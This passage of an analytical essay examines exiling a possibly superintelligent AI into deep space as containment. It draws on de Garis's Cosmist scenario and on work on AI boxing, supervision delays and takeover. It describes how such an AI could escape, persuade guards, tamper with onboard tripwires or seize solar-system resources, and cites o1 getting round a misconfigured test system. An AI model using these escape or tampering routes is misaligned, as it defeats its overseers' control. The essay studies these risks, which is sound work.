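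### A secret colony among the asteroids

The fifth and sixth chapters of de Garis's draft deal with leaving Earth. He presents the sequence as a sample scenario and says that the details are guesswork:

1. Intelligent machines cause a serious accident, or several, and the United Nations tries to ban AI above a set level.
2. Cosmists move to countries that ignore the ban, until pressure from the others makes those countries join it.
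3. Some of the richest and most able Cosmists form a secret society and set up a colony in space, which he calls Cosmosia.
4. The colonists start to build artilects in hidden rooms inside an asteroid.
5. The Terrans find out.

Cosmosia would have several hundred inhabitants. It would pose as a mining company, or perhaps as a religious order that supported itself by mining asteroids, which would explain why its members never returned to Earth. De Garis considered locating it in the asteroid belt, near the outer planets or in the Oort cloud, the distant shell of comets around the Solar System. He thought the stars were too far away for the engines he expected this century.

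Distance here protects the builders from the people on Earth, the opposite of its purpose in exile. A Cosmist state on Earth would be easy to spy on and could be destroyed in a single attack, but colonists in the asteroid belt would see missiles coming and have time to escape to other asteroids prepared in advance. De Garis accepts that the artilects the colonists build might turn on them first.

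Because they expect to be discovered, the colonists also take weapons small enough to hide, such as self-copying machines that attack human brains or eat plants. When the Terrans threaten the colony, the Cosmists reveal these weapons, and the two sides enter a standoff like the one between the United States and the Soviet Union. If war follows and the Cosmists win, they may return to Earth and kill the survivors, or ignore the planet and continue building. If the Terrans win, a later generation of Cosmists tries again. De Garis suspected that one of these attempts would eventually succeed.

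The draft also gives the Terrans' reply to the offer to build artilects in deep space. They argue that the artilects could kill the colonists and come back to Earth, so "our Terran fears will not be reduced with distance". The Terrans would spy on any colony, refuse it independence and destroy it if it broke away.

According to the 2008 paper, Terran politicians preparing for the worst may hope that the artilects will simply leave Earth. In the seventh chapter of the draft, de Garis guesses that artilects would be curious, would find Earth provincial and might set off to explore deep space. He gives the guess little weight, comparing a person who predicts an artilect's aims to a mouse speculating about what people think.

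### The first strike as a game

In the 2008 paper, de Garis argues that the Terrans must attack before artilects exist, while they can still win. The Cosmists can foresee this, so they arm themselves in advance. De Garis puts no numbers on the choice, but a simple game shows how much must be assumed for the argument to hold.

If the Cosmists promise to build artilects only at a great distance, each side can hold back or attack. The table gives the number of deaths the Terrans should expect if Earth has 8 billion people, a surprise attack on the Cosmists and their supporters kills 8 million, a war in which both sides attack kills 4 billion, and an unprepared Earth loses everyone. In the table, *p* is the chance that artilects built far away later destroy humanity.

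| | Cosmists hold back | Cosmists attack |
|---|---|---|
| Terrans hold back | *p* × 8 billion | 8 billion |
| Terrans attack | 8 million | 4 billion |

If the Terrans expect the Cosmists to attack, they do better to attack too, because this leads to 4 billion deaths rather than 8 billion. If they expect the Cosmists to hold back, attacking still leads to fewer deaths on average whenever *p* is more than 1 in 1,000. A Terran who puts the danger from distant artilects at even 1 per cent therefore has a reason to attack whatever the Cosmists do.

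Even if the artilects are certain to be harmless, so that *p* is zero, the Terrans still have to consider the chance *q* that the Cosmists attack. On average, holding back leads to *q* × 8 billion deaths, while attacking leads to *q* × 4 billion plus (1 − *q*) × 8 million. Attacking therefore leads to fewer deaths on average once *q* exceeds about 0.2 per cent, or 1 in 500. A promise to stay far away has to make both *p* and *q* tiny, and the Terrans have to believe it.

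The Cosmists may mean what they promise, since they mainly want to build artilects and be left alone by Earth. But a colony planning an attack would make the same promise to gain time, so the Terrans cannot use it to distinguish a peaceful colony from a hostile one. Watching the colony does not help much either, because a peaceful colony that fears a first strike would also hide and arm itself. Even a sincere promise holds only while somebody can punish a breach, and nobody on Earth could do that once the colony has artilects.

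States in an arms race face all of these difficulties. The Terrans face them too, and they also have no promise from the artilect itself. Even completely honest Cosmists could not speak for a machine whose behaviour they cannot predict, so their good faith can reduce *q* but not *p*.

The game's result is easy to reverse by changing its assumptions. It assumes that the Terrans count only deaths, see no wrong in killing millions of people on suspicion, and can be sure that a strike will work. If the Cosmists have weapons that survive a strike, attacking them kills 4 billion people even if the Cosmists would otherwise have held back, and the Terrans should attack only if *p* is above 50 per cent. This is why the colony in de Garis's story arms itself. The weapons protect the colony once they are ready, but until then they give the Terrans another reason to attack soon.

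War is much less certain than de Garis claimed. He got his figure of billions of dead by plotting the deaths in past wars, about 1 million in the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million in the First World War and 50 to 100 million in the Second, and extending the upward trend to the end of this century. The trend doesn't show whether the war will happen. The Cold War, which he used as a comparison, gave both sides reasons to consider striking first, but it ended without a nuclear exchange, partly because each side kept missiles that would have survived an attack.

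### What could make the promise believable

The Cosmists could let inspectors live in the colony. Suppose the Terrans put *p* at 10 per cent without inspections. If inspectors have probability *d* of both noticing a dangerous artilect and stopping it, the remaining risk is 10 per cent × (1 − *d*), which is below 1 in 1,000 only if *d* is more than 99 per cent.

The time between checks, plus the time for the news to travel and the time to act on it, also has to be shorter than the time the machine needs to get beyond anyone's control. News from Neptune takes about four hours to reach Earth, but Voyager 2 took twelve years to get to Neptune. The means of stopping the machine would therefore have to be in place from the start, like the remote-controlled bombs in Hippke and Learned's thought experiment set on the Moon. Even then, the order to use them would take another four hours to arrive.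 De Garis thought it possible, though not in the next fifty years or so, that an artilect could accelerate out of human control in seconds. Only people or devices near such a machine could respond in time.

It isn't obvious what the inspectors would look at. If artilects evolve as de Garis expected, nobody can read their aims from their circuits. Inspectors could count computers and power plants, which would work if a dangerous machine has to be large. But in his scenario, a device small enough to hold in one hand far exceeds the human brain, and the colonists could keep it in a locked room.

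The Cosmists would also want reassurance, because inspectors would reveal the colony's exact location to Earth. They could accept inspections if they were spread over enough asteroids to survive an attack even after the Terrans had found them. The Terrans would need to know that they could still act in five or ten years, so that waiting did not mean losing their only chance. If both sides had this security, neither would gain by acting first, and inspections would be much easier to agree on. But Moravec's forecast suggests that this security would not last, since he expected machines in space to develop faster than those on Earth.

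Dependence on Earth could also make a colony keep its promises. Moravec's research divisions behave while they have a parent company and customers on Earth, and NASA's lunar factory would have needed microchips from Earth. Moravec describes this dependence ending through bankruptcy, and de Garis describes colonists who planned from the start to do without Earth.

Moving the colony further away makes none of these conditions easier to meet. Distance gives the Terrans more warning of an attack by ordinary spacecraft, but it slows inspection and enforcement. If the Terrans want to be able to inspect the colony, it should be close, perhaps no further than the Moon.

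### Who first proposed the plan

Neither Moravec nor de Garis proposes launching machines once they are intelligent but before they surpass people, though their writings contain nearly all the elements of that plan. In Moravec's 1978 essay, machines leave at that stage, but for profit. In his 1993 essay, voters banish superintelligence for safety, but people rather than machines have to leave. The Cosmists in de Garis's draft leave to build an artilect, before any exists.

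One place to look for an earlier statement is Elon University's collection of predictions from the 1990s, which lists the story of the orphaned space division as a forecast about "Human-Machine Interaction", dated 1995. The collection also includes seven excerpts from the same interview, and none of them recommends sending a machine away. Another warning from those years, *March of the Machines* (1997) by the British cybernetics professor Kevin Warwick, is about robots coming to rule people on Earth.

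The exact plan has no known author. Someone may well have written it down earlier, on a mailing list or in a short story, and it is simple enough that several people could have thought of it independently.

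## What distance adds to containment, from 2012 to 2026

De Garis's Terrans refused to let anyone build artilects even in deep space, because they did not think distance would make it safer. Research on containment offers a way to check that judgement. Most of it deals with locked-down computers on Earth, but much of the reasoning also applies to machines sent into space.

### Why a barrier can only buy time

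An oracle is a confined AI that acts on the world only by answering questions. In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom examined ways of controlling one and found that even this narrow design raises considerable problems. In *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* (2013), Armstrong made the case for trying it anyway, arguing that an oracle is "strictly safer" than an AI that can act freely and that people can add further precautions. He also warned that the people who read its answers can still be manipulated, or may come to depend on the machine.

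His comparison assumes that people would otherwise build the AI without confinement. If a barrier gives developers the confidence to build an AI they would not otherwise have built, it adds to the danger. A rocket ready to take a troublesome machine away could have the same effect.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) also separates containment from alignment. One kind of containment is boxing, which *Superintelligence 13*, a reading group's summary of one chapter, describes as minimising the machine's interaction with the world. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) lists other kinds from the book: rewards that humans control, inferior hardware or data, and tripwires that shut the machine down if it becomes too dangerous.

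Sending a machine into deep space is a form of boxing. According to an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum about *option control*, an agent's options depend on both its environment and its capabilities. A launch changes only the environment, so a machine that keeps improving in space can regain options that the launch took away.

According to *Superintelligence 20*, a later post from the reading group, Bostrom regards limits on capability as a short-term measure, because people will eventually want to choose an AI's goals. The machine may also become more capable while the barrier around it stays roughly as strong as when people built it. And people built the machine to use it, which requires an opening in the barrier every time.

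The same post describes a timing problem. A machine that is too simple cannot represent human values, and a superintelligent one may resist attempts to change its motives. The best time to set its aims is therefore in between, which is roughly when the exile plan would launch it. Containment is supposed to give engineers time to work on alignment, but exile would take the machine away just when that work had the best chance of succeeding. They could keep working on a copy, but then the machine would still be on Earth.

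The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom the reading group quotes, doubts that alignment is so hard. He argued that a machine clever enough to manipulate people must understand human morality, and he saw no clear reason why getting it to follow that morality would then be difficult. If he is right, there is no need to send machines away to keep people safe. But understanding morality doesn't ensure that a machine will follow it, just as a con artist can know what other people think is wrong and still be dishonest.

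### What distance does to each kind of harm

Distance works best against direct physical action. A machine near Neptune cannot seize a power station or cover farmland with solar panels. But Bostrom (2014), in the interview *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*, said the danger lay in a machine's mind, not its body. He thought a superintelligence with no physical means of its own might get people to act for it or give it what it needed to build its own technology.

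Radio contact with computers on Earth remains possible, though distance makes it much harder. A signal's strength falls with the square of distance. Neptune is about 11,700 times as far away as the Moon, so a signal from there arrives about 137 million times weaker if the transmitter and antennas are the same. To match a 20-watt transmitter on the Moon, a machine there would need to transmit at about 2.7 gigawatts, roughly the output of two or three large nuclear reactors.

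Ordinary computers could not pick up signals from a small transmitter at that range. Contact would have to pass through a few very large dishes, which their owners can point elsewhere or disconnect from other networks. This is an improvement over keeping the machine in a building on Earth, where it may have connections that nobody has noticed. The advantage would shrink if the machine could build a bigger transmitter, and would mostly disappear if someone connected a dish to the internet for convenience.

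A distant AI can still persuade anyone who listens to it. In the thought experiment by Hippke and Learned, the AI on the Moon offers its keepers something valuable, such as a cure for cancer, and asks for something small, such as 10 per cent more computing power. Accepting looks reasonable, but it begins a trade with no clear limit. A guard with a dying daughter might agree to more than the rules allow. If the public finds out, some people may also support the AI, either for religious reasons or because they think it cruel to imprison a mind that says it is in pain.

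There is little evidence that persuasion would work. Alfonseca and colleagues cite a 2002 experiment by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who played the AI in private text conversations and talked volunteers into letting him out. He had very few volunteers and did not publish the conversations. The experiment is a reason not to rely on a guard's resolve, but it can't be used to estimate how often guards would give in.

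If the machine is at Neptune, no guard can simply let it out, and conversation with Earth slows to fewer than three exchanges a day, so colleagues could read every message before anyone answered. But people on Earth could still build what the machine described. Hippke and Learned ask what researchers should do if the cure for cancer turns out to be a plan for tiny robots that nobody understands. If the robots are dangerous, receiving the plan from Neptune instead of the next room doesn't make them any safer.

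Hippke and Learned also argue that an AI with any chance of escaping in each period will eventually be free. At 1 per cent a year, escape becomes more likely than not after 69 years. But the argument depends on the chance staying roughly constant. If it starts at 1 per cent and halves every year, the total chance of escape is only about 2 per cent, however long the AI is held. A prison on the Moon stays the same distance away, but a probe leaving the Solar System becomes harder to reach and hear every year, so the chance of escape might fall. It would rise instead if the machine's abilities grew faster than the distance.

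Distance delays physical return by an amount that depends on the engine. At Voyager 1's speed, a craft would need more than eight years to get from Neptune to Earth. At 1 per cent of the speed of light, the trip would take 17 days. Nobody has such an engine, but people who launch a machine because they expect it to surpass them cannot assume it will never build a better engine than theirs.

### The copies that stay behind

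Unlike a drum of plutonium, an AI can be launched into space and still remain on Earth, because the launch removes only the copy of its weights on board.

Developers normally keep backups of a model and earlier versions saved during training. If customers use the model, there are more copies in data centres, and someone may have stolen another without being noticed. For the launch to contain the model, somebody would have to find and erase all of these. If there were ten storage sites, each with a 95 per cent chance of being completely erased, the chance of clearing all ten would be only about 60 per cent, not counting any copies nobody knew about.

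Even if an intelligent machine were successfully sent into deep space, the engineers, knowledge, chips and data needed to train another would remain on Earth. Other developers might be close behind, and how close matters a great deal to the timing of a launch. Bostrom saw no prospect of people giving up AI research, because many separate fields contribute to it and people all over the world have strong reasons to make the next small advance.

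Academic papers on containment have mostly dealt with whether an AI could escape. A contributor to the online discussion *Nick Bostrom’s TED talk on Superintelligence is now online* thought the main problem was instead that even perfect containment of one AI would not stop somebody else from building an unfriendly one. On this view, people want to work out quickly how to make a friendly AI so that they can build it first.

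A stored copy of the system harms nobody until somebody runs it, and the same is true of the machine on the launch pad. If people can erase the remaining copies, or guarantee that nobody will ever run them, they can also erase this one or switch it off, and save the cost of the rocket. Exile therefore protects people from the system only when deletion would protect them too. Unlike deletion, exile lets the machine survive, which could matter if it has moral claims of its own, or if it would resist deletion but agree to leave.

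The objection is weaker for a machine that changes after launch. If it learns for years in space, the backups on Earth hold an earlier and perhaps harmless version. If someone ran a backup, it could still develop in a similar way, although the result might differ. The objection would fail altogether if nobody could copy the intelligence because it depended on the physical quirks of one piece of hardware. De Garis's evolved circuits might have come close to this, but present AI models do not.

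For exile to remove the danger, all of these would have to be true:

- Nobody on Earth keeps a copy of the weights and runs it.
- Nobody trains an equally dangerous machine afterwards.
- The machine has done nothing before the launch that will go on causing harm without it, such as winning over people who will act on its behalf.
- Nobody who receives its signals acts on them in a way that does harm.
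- The machine never comes back or sends anything dangerous in its place.

Distance makes the last two easier to achieve. People on Earth would still have to meet the other three even if the machine were already at Proxima Centauri.

### Giving orders to a machine near Neptune

Suppose people keep a radio link so that they can supervise the machine, and that it honestly reports everything it does. With a delay of 4 hours 10 minutes each way, and an hour for the supervisors to decide what to do, events go like this:

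| Time since the machine began (hours:minutes) | Event |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | The machine starts something its supervisors would forbid, and its report leaves for Earth |
| 4:10 | The report arrives |
| 5:10 | The supervisors send an order to stop |
| 9:20 | The order reaches the machine |

Even if supervisors answered instantly, the machine would have 8 hours 20 minutes to act before their reply arrived. The delay matters more the faster the machine works. If it works a hundred times as fast as a skilled person, it would do 833 hours of human work in that time, or nearly five months' work at 40 hours a week. On the Moon, the same machine would do a little over four minutes of human work before a reply arrived.

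The supervisors could require the machine to ask permission before each important step and wait for the reply. This rule limits the machine to about 1,050 such steps a year if it asks one question at a time. The rule also relies on the machine to wait, which a misaligned machine might not do.

A timer could instead cut the machine's power unless new permission keeps arriving from Earth, so the machine would gain nothing by ignoring its radio. But this is slower than an order to stop. The supervisors see the problem after 4 hours 10 minutes and send no more permissions. The last one they sent takes another 4 hours 10 minutes to arrive. If each permission lasts a day, the machine can run for 32 hours 20 minutes after it first misbehaves. An automatic tripwire on board could react at once, without a signal from Earth. It would therefore work just as well in a laboratory on Earth, where technicians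 could also check it for tampering. Near Neptune, the machine would have years to tamper with it without such checks.

People could avoid persuasion and dangerous designs by cutting the link completely, but they would then lose all reports from the machine and any use of it. Alfonseca and colleagues say that the equivalent on Earth, keeping an AI inside a Faraday cage (a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals), would mean giving up the enormous benefits that a superintelligence might bring. The philosopher David Chalmers, quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), thought that a perfectly leakproof system would be pointless even if people could build one. Someone who only wants to be rid of a machine may not mind losing its services, but losing warning is more serious, because people would no longer know what it was doing or whether it had turned round. Telescopes might show an engine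 firing or the heat of a large factory, but not what the machine intended.

Silent exile also requires everyone's cooperation. Hippke and Learned point out that nobody can contain a message from space that arrives repeatedly, perhaps where amateurs can pick it up. An existing declaration of principles on signals from other civilisations recommends sharing the recordings with scientists everywhere. Silent exile would need the opposite rule, and a single owner of a large enough dish could break it.

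A possible compromise is to let the confined AI answer only yes or no, a proposal by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy that Alfonseca and colleagues mention. At Neptune's distance, if the keepers wait for each answer before asking the next question, they receive about 1,050 answers a year, which is as much information as about 130 characters of plain text. This makes it very hard for the machine to send a harmful design, and nearly as hard to send a useful one.

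Despite their argument, Hippke and Learned strongly encourage people to read a message from another civilisation, because they think the risk is very small and the possible benefit very large. But they are considering an unknown sender who may well be friendly. Messages from an exiled machine call for more caution, because people would have exiled it when they already suspected it was dangerous.

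### What the impossibility theorem proves

The paper by Alfonseca and colleagues is best known for a theorem that may seem to rule out every barrier. They imagine that people hold a superintelligence in a perfect box, test it there, and want to be certain it will do no harm once it can act. They define a machine as containable if people have a control strategy that blocks it whenever it would harm humans and lets it run otherwise.

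The proof relies on the halting problem. Some computer programs finish and others run for ever. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no single procedure can correctly determine which will happen for every program and every input. Alfonseca and colleagues turn this into a result about harm:

1. Suppose someone has a perfect checker that can determine, for any program, whether it will harm people.
2. Take any program T and write a new one that first runs T in isolation and then, if T ever finishes, carries out a harmful instruction.
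3. The new program harms people exactly when T finishes, so the checker's answer also reveals whether T finishes.
4. The checker would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so nobody can have a perfect checker.

For example, T could search for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stop if it found one. According to Goldbach's conjecture, unproven since 1742, no such number exists. The checker would have to settle the conjecture to clear the new program as harmless.

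Alfonseca and colleagues then assume that a superintelligence can run any program, so a checker for it would have to handle every program. They conclude that no algorithm can solve the containment problem in general.

This worst-case result means that no checker gets every program right. It leaves open whether a good checker would fail on the particular machine that people want to confine. Anyone can see that a program which prints one word and stops will halt, even though the halting problem is unsolvable in general. The same is true of busy beavers, which the paper uses as an illustration. A busy beaver is a simple machine that writes as many symbols as any machine of its size can before stopping. No general method can identify busy beavers of every size, but people can settle particular sizes. In 2021 the question was still open for machines with five internal states, where the best known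 candidate runs for 47,176,870 steps. In 2024 the Busy Beaver Challenge, an online collaboration, proved that no machine of that size beats it.

Alfonseca and colleagues accept much of this. They note that people use their phones even though nobody can prove that opening an app will not start a nuclear war. They also allow that approximate methods might make the error rate arbitrarily small, though never zero. But they doubt that this confidence extends to superintelligence, because formal proofs of safety work only for restricted programs with restricted inputs, and a superintelligence would take in the state of the whole world. This practical worry is sensible, but the theorem does not prove it.

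A barrier also doesn't have to predict anything. A control program that blocked every action would contain any machine, and it would fail the paper's definition only because it also blocked harmless actions. The title of *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) states the limit more exactly. A gatekeeper can refuse whatever it cannot prove safe, as long as people accept that it will refuse some safe programs too. The paper also considers an imaginary device that correctly answers every halting question about ordinary programs. Even this would raise the limit by only one level, because the device could not do the same for machines that contained such a device.

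Empty space obstructs harmless and harmful machines alike, so the theorem does not affect whether a machine could return from Neptune. It does affect how people should handle the machine's messages. If the machine sends a complicated program, its keepers have no general method for finding out whether the program is safe to run.

A related result, Rice's theorem, affects the first step of the plan, recognising that a machine has become intelligent. The theorem rules out a general test for any property of what a program computes that some programs have and others lack. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) sets out the proof, which uses the same method of making a program's behaviour depend on whether another program finishes. Alfonseca and colleagues apply the theorem to superintelligence and conclude that people may not know when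 it has arrived. Here too, the proof rules out only a test that works for every conceivable machine. People can still learn a lot about a particular machine by giving it difficult work and watching what it does.

### Trusting a barrier

In 2026, AI systems reached outside networks during tests that their developers believed were isolated. Such failures show that the barrier people build may not match the one they describe. Suppose engineers calculate that a barrier, if set up correctly, has a one-in-a-million chance of failing in a year, but there is a 1 per cent chance that they set it up wrongly and it does not work at all. The real chance of failure is then about 1 in 100, ten thousand times their figure. Improving the design would hardly change it, so they would do better to have other people look for mistakes.

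Exile has one clear advantage here, because a configuration error can't shorten the 4.5 billion kilometres to Neptune. But people can still make mistakes with the radio link, the timer that cuts the power and the list of copies to erase. When containment fails during a test on Earth, engineers can go to the building and disconnect the computers. If they discover a fault in the timer after the machine has reached Neptune, a repair crew would need years to get there.

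## Whether a machine with the Solar System would leave Earth alone, a dispute since 2013

A barrier that may eventually fail matters less if the machine behind it would not try to return. Many supporters of sending AI into space expect it to stay away, because the rest of the Solar System holds far more energy and material than Earth does. Others expect a machine with those resources to take Earth's small share as well. Much depends on what a machine could do with a whole planetary system. Armstrong and Sandberg worked this out in 2013.

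### Taking Mercury apart

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, calculated how soon people could send self-reproducing probes to every galaxy within reach. Their result means that the puzzle Tipler discussed, why no alien probes have reached us, applies to probes from millions of other galaxies as well as our own.

The launches need enormous amounts of energy. Armstrong and Sandberg would get it from a Dyson swarm, a cloud of solar collectors orbiting the Sun, made from material mined on Mercury. Solar panels on the planet's surface would power the first mines and a mass driver, an electric catapult that throws material into space. Factories would turn the material into collectors, which would beam power back to Mercury to mine and launch more. This loop could keep growing until it had used up the planet.

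The timetable rests on five assumptions:

1. The work starts with one square kilometre of solar panels.
2. A third of the sunlight that falls on the collectors reaches Mercury as usable power.
3. A tenth of that power lifts material off the planet, and the rest goes into processing or is lost.
4. It takes five years to turn material into a collector in the right orbit.
5. Half of Mercury's mass is suitable for collectors.

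On these figures, the first square kilometre of collectors can lift about 33 kilograms a second, or roughly five million tonnes in five years. Half of that is enough to build about 670 more square kilometres, each of which can then do the same. In Armstrong and Sandberg's simulation, the power supply first rises in five-year steps, then gradually shifts to smooth exponential growth. Mercury is gone after 31 years and 85 days. Most of its mass leaves in the last four years, so the planet would look nearly intact for more than two decades. The completed swarm would collect enough energy in about six hours to launch 1.5 billion fusion-powered probes, two for each of 760 million galaxies.

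A simplified version of the model, which gives 36 years instead of 31, shows which assumptions matter most.

| Assumption changed | Time to dismantle Mercury |
|---|---|
| None | 36 years |
| A tenth as much power for lifting | 59 years |
| Ten years to make a collector instead of five | 63 years |

With a tenth of the power, the work takes less than twice as long, because exponential growth soon makes up the loss. Doubling the time it takes to make a collector has a slightly bigger effect. The result also depends on Armstrong and Sandberg's assumption that machines can do any task people can, including building more machines. As with NASA's lunar factory, any part that still had to come from Earth would hold up the work.

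Heat looks like a bigger obstacle than the timetable allows for. Pulling Mercury apart against its own gravity takes 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules. If that is a tenth of the energy used, the other nine-tenths come to about 1.6 × 10³¹ joules. If only 1 per cent of this stayed on the planet as heat during the last four years, the surface would have to reach nearly 4,000°C to radiate it away, far above the boiling point of iron. Armstrong and Sandberg mention the difficulty of cooling the core but do not include it in their five assumptions.

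A machine could avoid most of this problem by taking less of Mercury. Armstrong and Sandberg think the most likely collector is a film about a thousandth of a millimetre thick. Enclosing the Sun in an iron film that thin would take only about a thousandth of Mercury's mass, not counting supports.

Even a small swarm that captured 1 per cent of the Sun's output would give a machine about 22 million times as much power as all the sunlight that reaches Earth. Exile cuts the machine off from Earth's power stations and data centres, but it puts a far larger, unguarded supply of energy within its reach. Sunlight near Neptune is about a nine-hundredth as strong as it is near Earth, which would slow the machine's progress until it could travel closer to the Sun.

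### Earth's share of the sunlight

The hopeful argument starts from the same abundance. If nearly everything a machine could want lies elsewhere, and Earth comes with eight billion people who would fight for it, the machine has no reason to bother with Earth. Yudkowsky describes this as a common claim among effective accelerationists, who want companies to develop AI as fast as possible. He answered them in 2024 in a Twitter thread, republished as MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded.)

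His reply turns on how much sunlight Earth receives. Earth blocks as much light as a flat disc with a radius *R* of 6.4 million metres. By the time sunlight has travelled the distance *D* to Earth, 150 billion metres, it has spread over a sphere of that radius. Earth's share is the area of the disc divided by the area of the sphere:

πR² ÷ 4πD² = (R ÷ 2D)² = (6.4 × 10⁶ ÷ 3 × 10¹¹)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

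Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. A machine that enclosed the Sun would have to give up that fraction of its energy to leave a gap for Earth. Yudkowsky compared the machine to the French billionaire Bernard Arnault, whose fortune he put at 170 billion dollars. The same fraction of that fortune is 77 dollars, and Arnault would need some reason to send it to a stranger beyond being able to afford it.

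Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares had pointed out in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that the machine doesn't have to choose between Earth and the rest of the Solar System. It can take both, as long as Earth yields more than the machine uses to collect it. It could also kill everyone without landing on Earth, because the planet would freeze once the collectors blocked its sunlight. *On Eating the Sun*, a post from January 2025, adds that the Sun contains most of the mass within four light-years and that a machine could use this mass for computing. If the machine dismantled the Sun, a gap in the swarm would no longer help, and somebody would have to supply Earth with artificial light.

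A simple inequality shows what the two sides disagree about. Let *g* be what the machine gains by taking Earth's sunlight, as a share of its income. Let *k* be the value it places on people's survival, *t* what it would earn by trading with them, and *c* what taking Earth would cost it, including any retaliation. The machine leaves Earth alone if

*k* + *t* + *c* > *g*

Yudkowsky argues that if *k*, *t* and *c* are all zero, the machine takes the sunlight however small *g* is. His critics reply that *g* is so small that almost any value above zero on the left would be enough for the machine to leave Earth alone.

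The machine might not want the whole Sun, but Yudkowsky doubts that companies would settle for an AI with such modest wishes. He argues that if OpenAI built one that escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would count it as a failure and build another. He also thinks that training on difficult problems produces persistence. In a 2024 security test, OpenAI's model o1 had to break into software that had failed to start. The model found a misconfigured control system, used it to start a new copy of the software, and had the copy print the secret it was looking for.

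This example shows persistence on a task that people had set, which is very different from wanting a star. But the hopeful argument works only if every machine in space is easily satisfied, including any that the first machine builds. A lazy machine might build a hard-working one to save itself trouble. People could launch only lazy machines, but the machines they feared were probably not lazy.

### Slight concern for people

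The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied to Soares that the real question was whether an AI would care about people even a tiny amount. He guessed that killing everyone would gain a machine between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. The largest part of that gain would come from avoiding delay. A machine that kept Earth habitable might expand a month to a year later, and in that time the expansion of the universe would carry a few more distant galaxies out of its reach.

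A trillionth of humanity's resources is about 100 dollars a year. Christiano observed that people spend far more than this on all sorts of causes, including the welfare of creatures they hardly think about. Burning the biosphere for fuel, another possibility Soares raised, would give the machine very little extra energy. Soares recalled, without checking, that a square metre of biosphere holds about ten times the energy it receives from sunlight in a day. If that is right, burning everything alive on Earth would yield as much energy as the Sun gives off in 0.4 milliseconds.

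Soares thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans, but he expected it to replace us with an improved imitation, much as people who love nature might redesign it to remove the suffering of wild animals. Others raised darker versions of this worry on LessWrong, in the discussion of Yudkowsky's thread, titled there *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*. One commenter asked why a machine that could have a trillionth part of kindness couldn't also have a trillionth part of pleasure in its enemies' suffering.

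Another commenter offered a different comparison with Arnault. Suppose he took over your company, which had earned 77 dollars a year, and built it into one that earned 170 billion. If you then asked him for 77 dollars a year so that you didn't starve, he might well agree, because you would be asking to keep something you already had. The request sounds more reasonable in this version, but it would persuade only someone who feels that a previous owner has some claim.

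Ryan Greenblatt estimated the chance that AIs would spare people in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), which he described as low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. He assumed that misaligned AIs had already seized nearly all power. He thought there was an 85 per cent chance that they would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, and a 20 per cent chance that a slight motive would not be enough, because the AIs might be impatient, be locked in a race with each other, or never get round to it. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives his estimate of about a 70 per cent chance that slight motives exist and suffice. After adding other causes of death, he estimated a 25 per cent chance of extinction and expected about half of all people to die. A reader who accepted the structure of his argument put the chance of even slight concern at no more than 10 to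 15 per cent.

Greenblatt's notes also distinguish keeping people alive from leaving Earth alone, which the hopeful argument treats as one outcome. A machine with a slight motive to keep people alive might still boil the oceans and house everyone in a shelter. Yudkowsky calculated that keeping every human body running would take 800 gigawatts, or 100 watts per person. This is about two parts in a million billion of the Sun's output, and less than 1/200,000 of the sunlight that falls on Earth. A machine that cared only enough to give up the 800 gigawatts, but not Earth's sunlight, would keep people alive and still take the planet.

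*What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly 'nice'?*, a LessWrong post from September 2024, called the dispute unresolved, and it still is. The machine would give up little by sparing Earth, which is a good reason to doubt that people would certainly die. But it would need to care about people at least a little, and in a way they would welcome. Making a machine care in that way is an alignment problem, which sending it into space was supposed to avoid.

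### Trade and fear

Trade seems to offer Earth protection even if the machine isn't kind. The economist David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage shows that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either. Each country wants 30 of both. Without trade, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania works 50. If Freedonia makes all the buns and 15 of the hot dogs, and Sylvania makes the other hot dogs, Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania works 45.

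The law assumes that Sylvania keeps its land and its people stay alive. It doesn't show that Freedonia gains more by trading than by taking the land. After the car arrived, there were still jobs that horses could do, but often not enough to pay for their hay. For people to live by trading with a machine, what they supply from Earth must be worth more to the machine than what it could make there itself. Sending the machine into deep space makes this harder, because a machine that can survive there can already do without us, and it can exchange little with Earth except information.

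People might still have some value that the machine would regret losing. *Epistle to the Successor*, a letter to a future AI posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a machine that expects to learn much more should keep its options open. Preserving the biosphere may take fewer resources than destroying it and recreating it later. This is sensible advice for a curious machine, but the machine could follow it by storing only seeds, genetic records and a few thousand people.

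Fear might also lead the machine to spare Earth. One commenter on *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth* suggested that superintelligences elsewhere might see how it had treated its makers and refuse to trust it. This would restrain the machine only if it cared about partners it might never meet, but it would need perhaps millions of years to rule out their existence. By then it would control so much that Earth would matter even less to it.

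Retaliation by people is a more immediate threat, at least early on. A machine that has just arrived among the asteroids may have only one damaged spacecraft and a few robots. Attacking Earth would risk everything it has for something it can't yet use. Whatever it wants in the long run, its best course is to behave well and grow, which is how Moravec's temporary peace begins. People can therefore learn very little about its long-term aims from its good behaviour in those years.

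Weakness can make a machine on Earth more dangerous. Christiano and Greenblatt both thought that a weak AI might kill a great many people during a takeover because it had no gentler way to win. A machine far out in space would lack the means to do this, so exile would help. But Greenblatt attributed 15 of the 25 percentage points in his estimate of extinction risk to industrial expansion after the takeover. Exile would not prevent that expansion and could let it start earlier.

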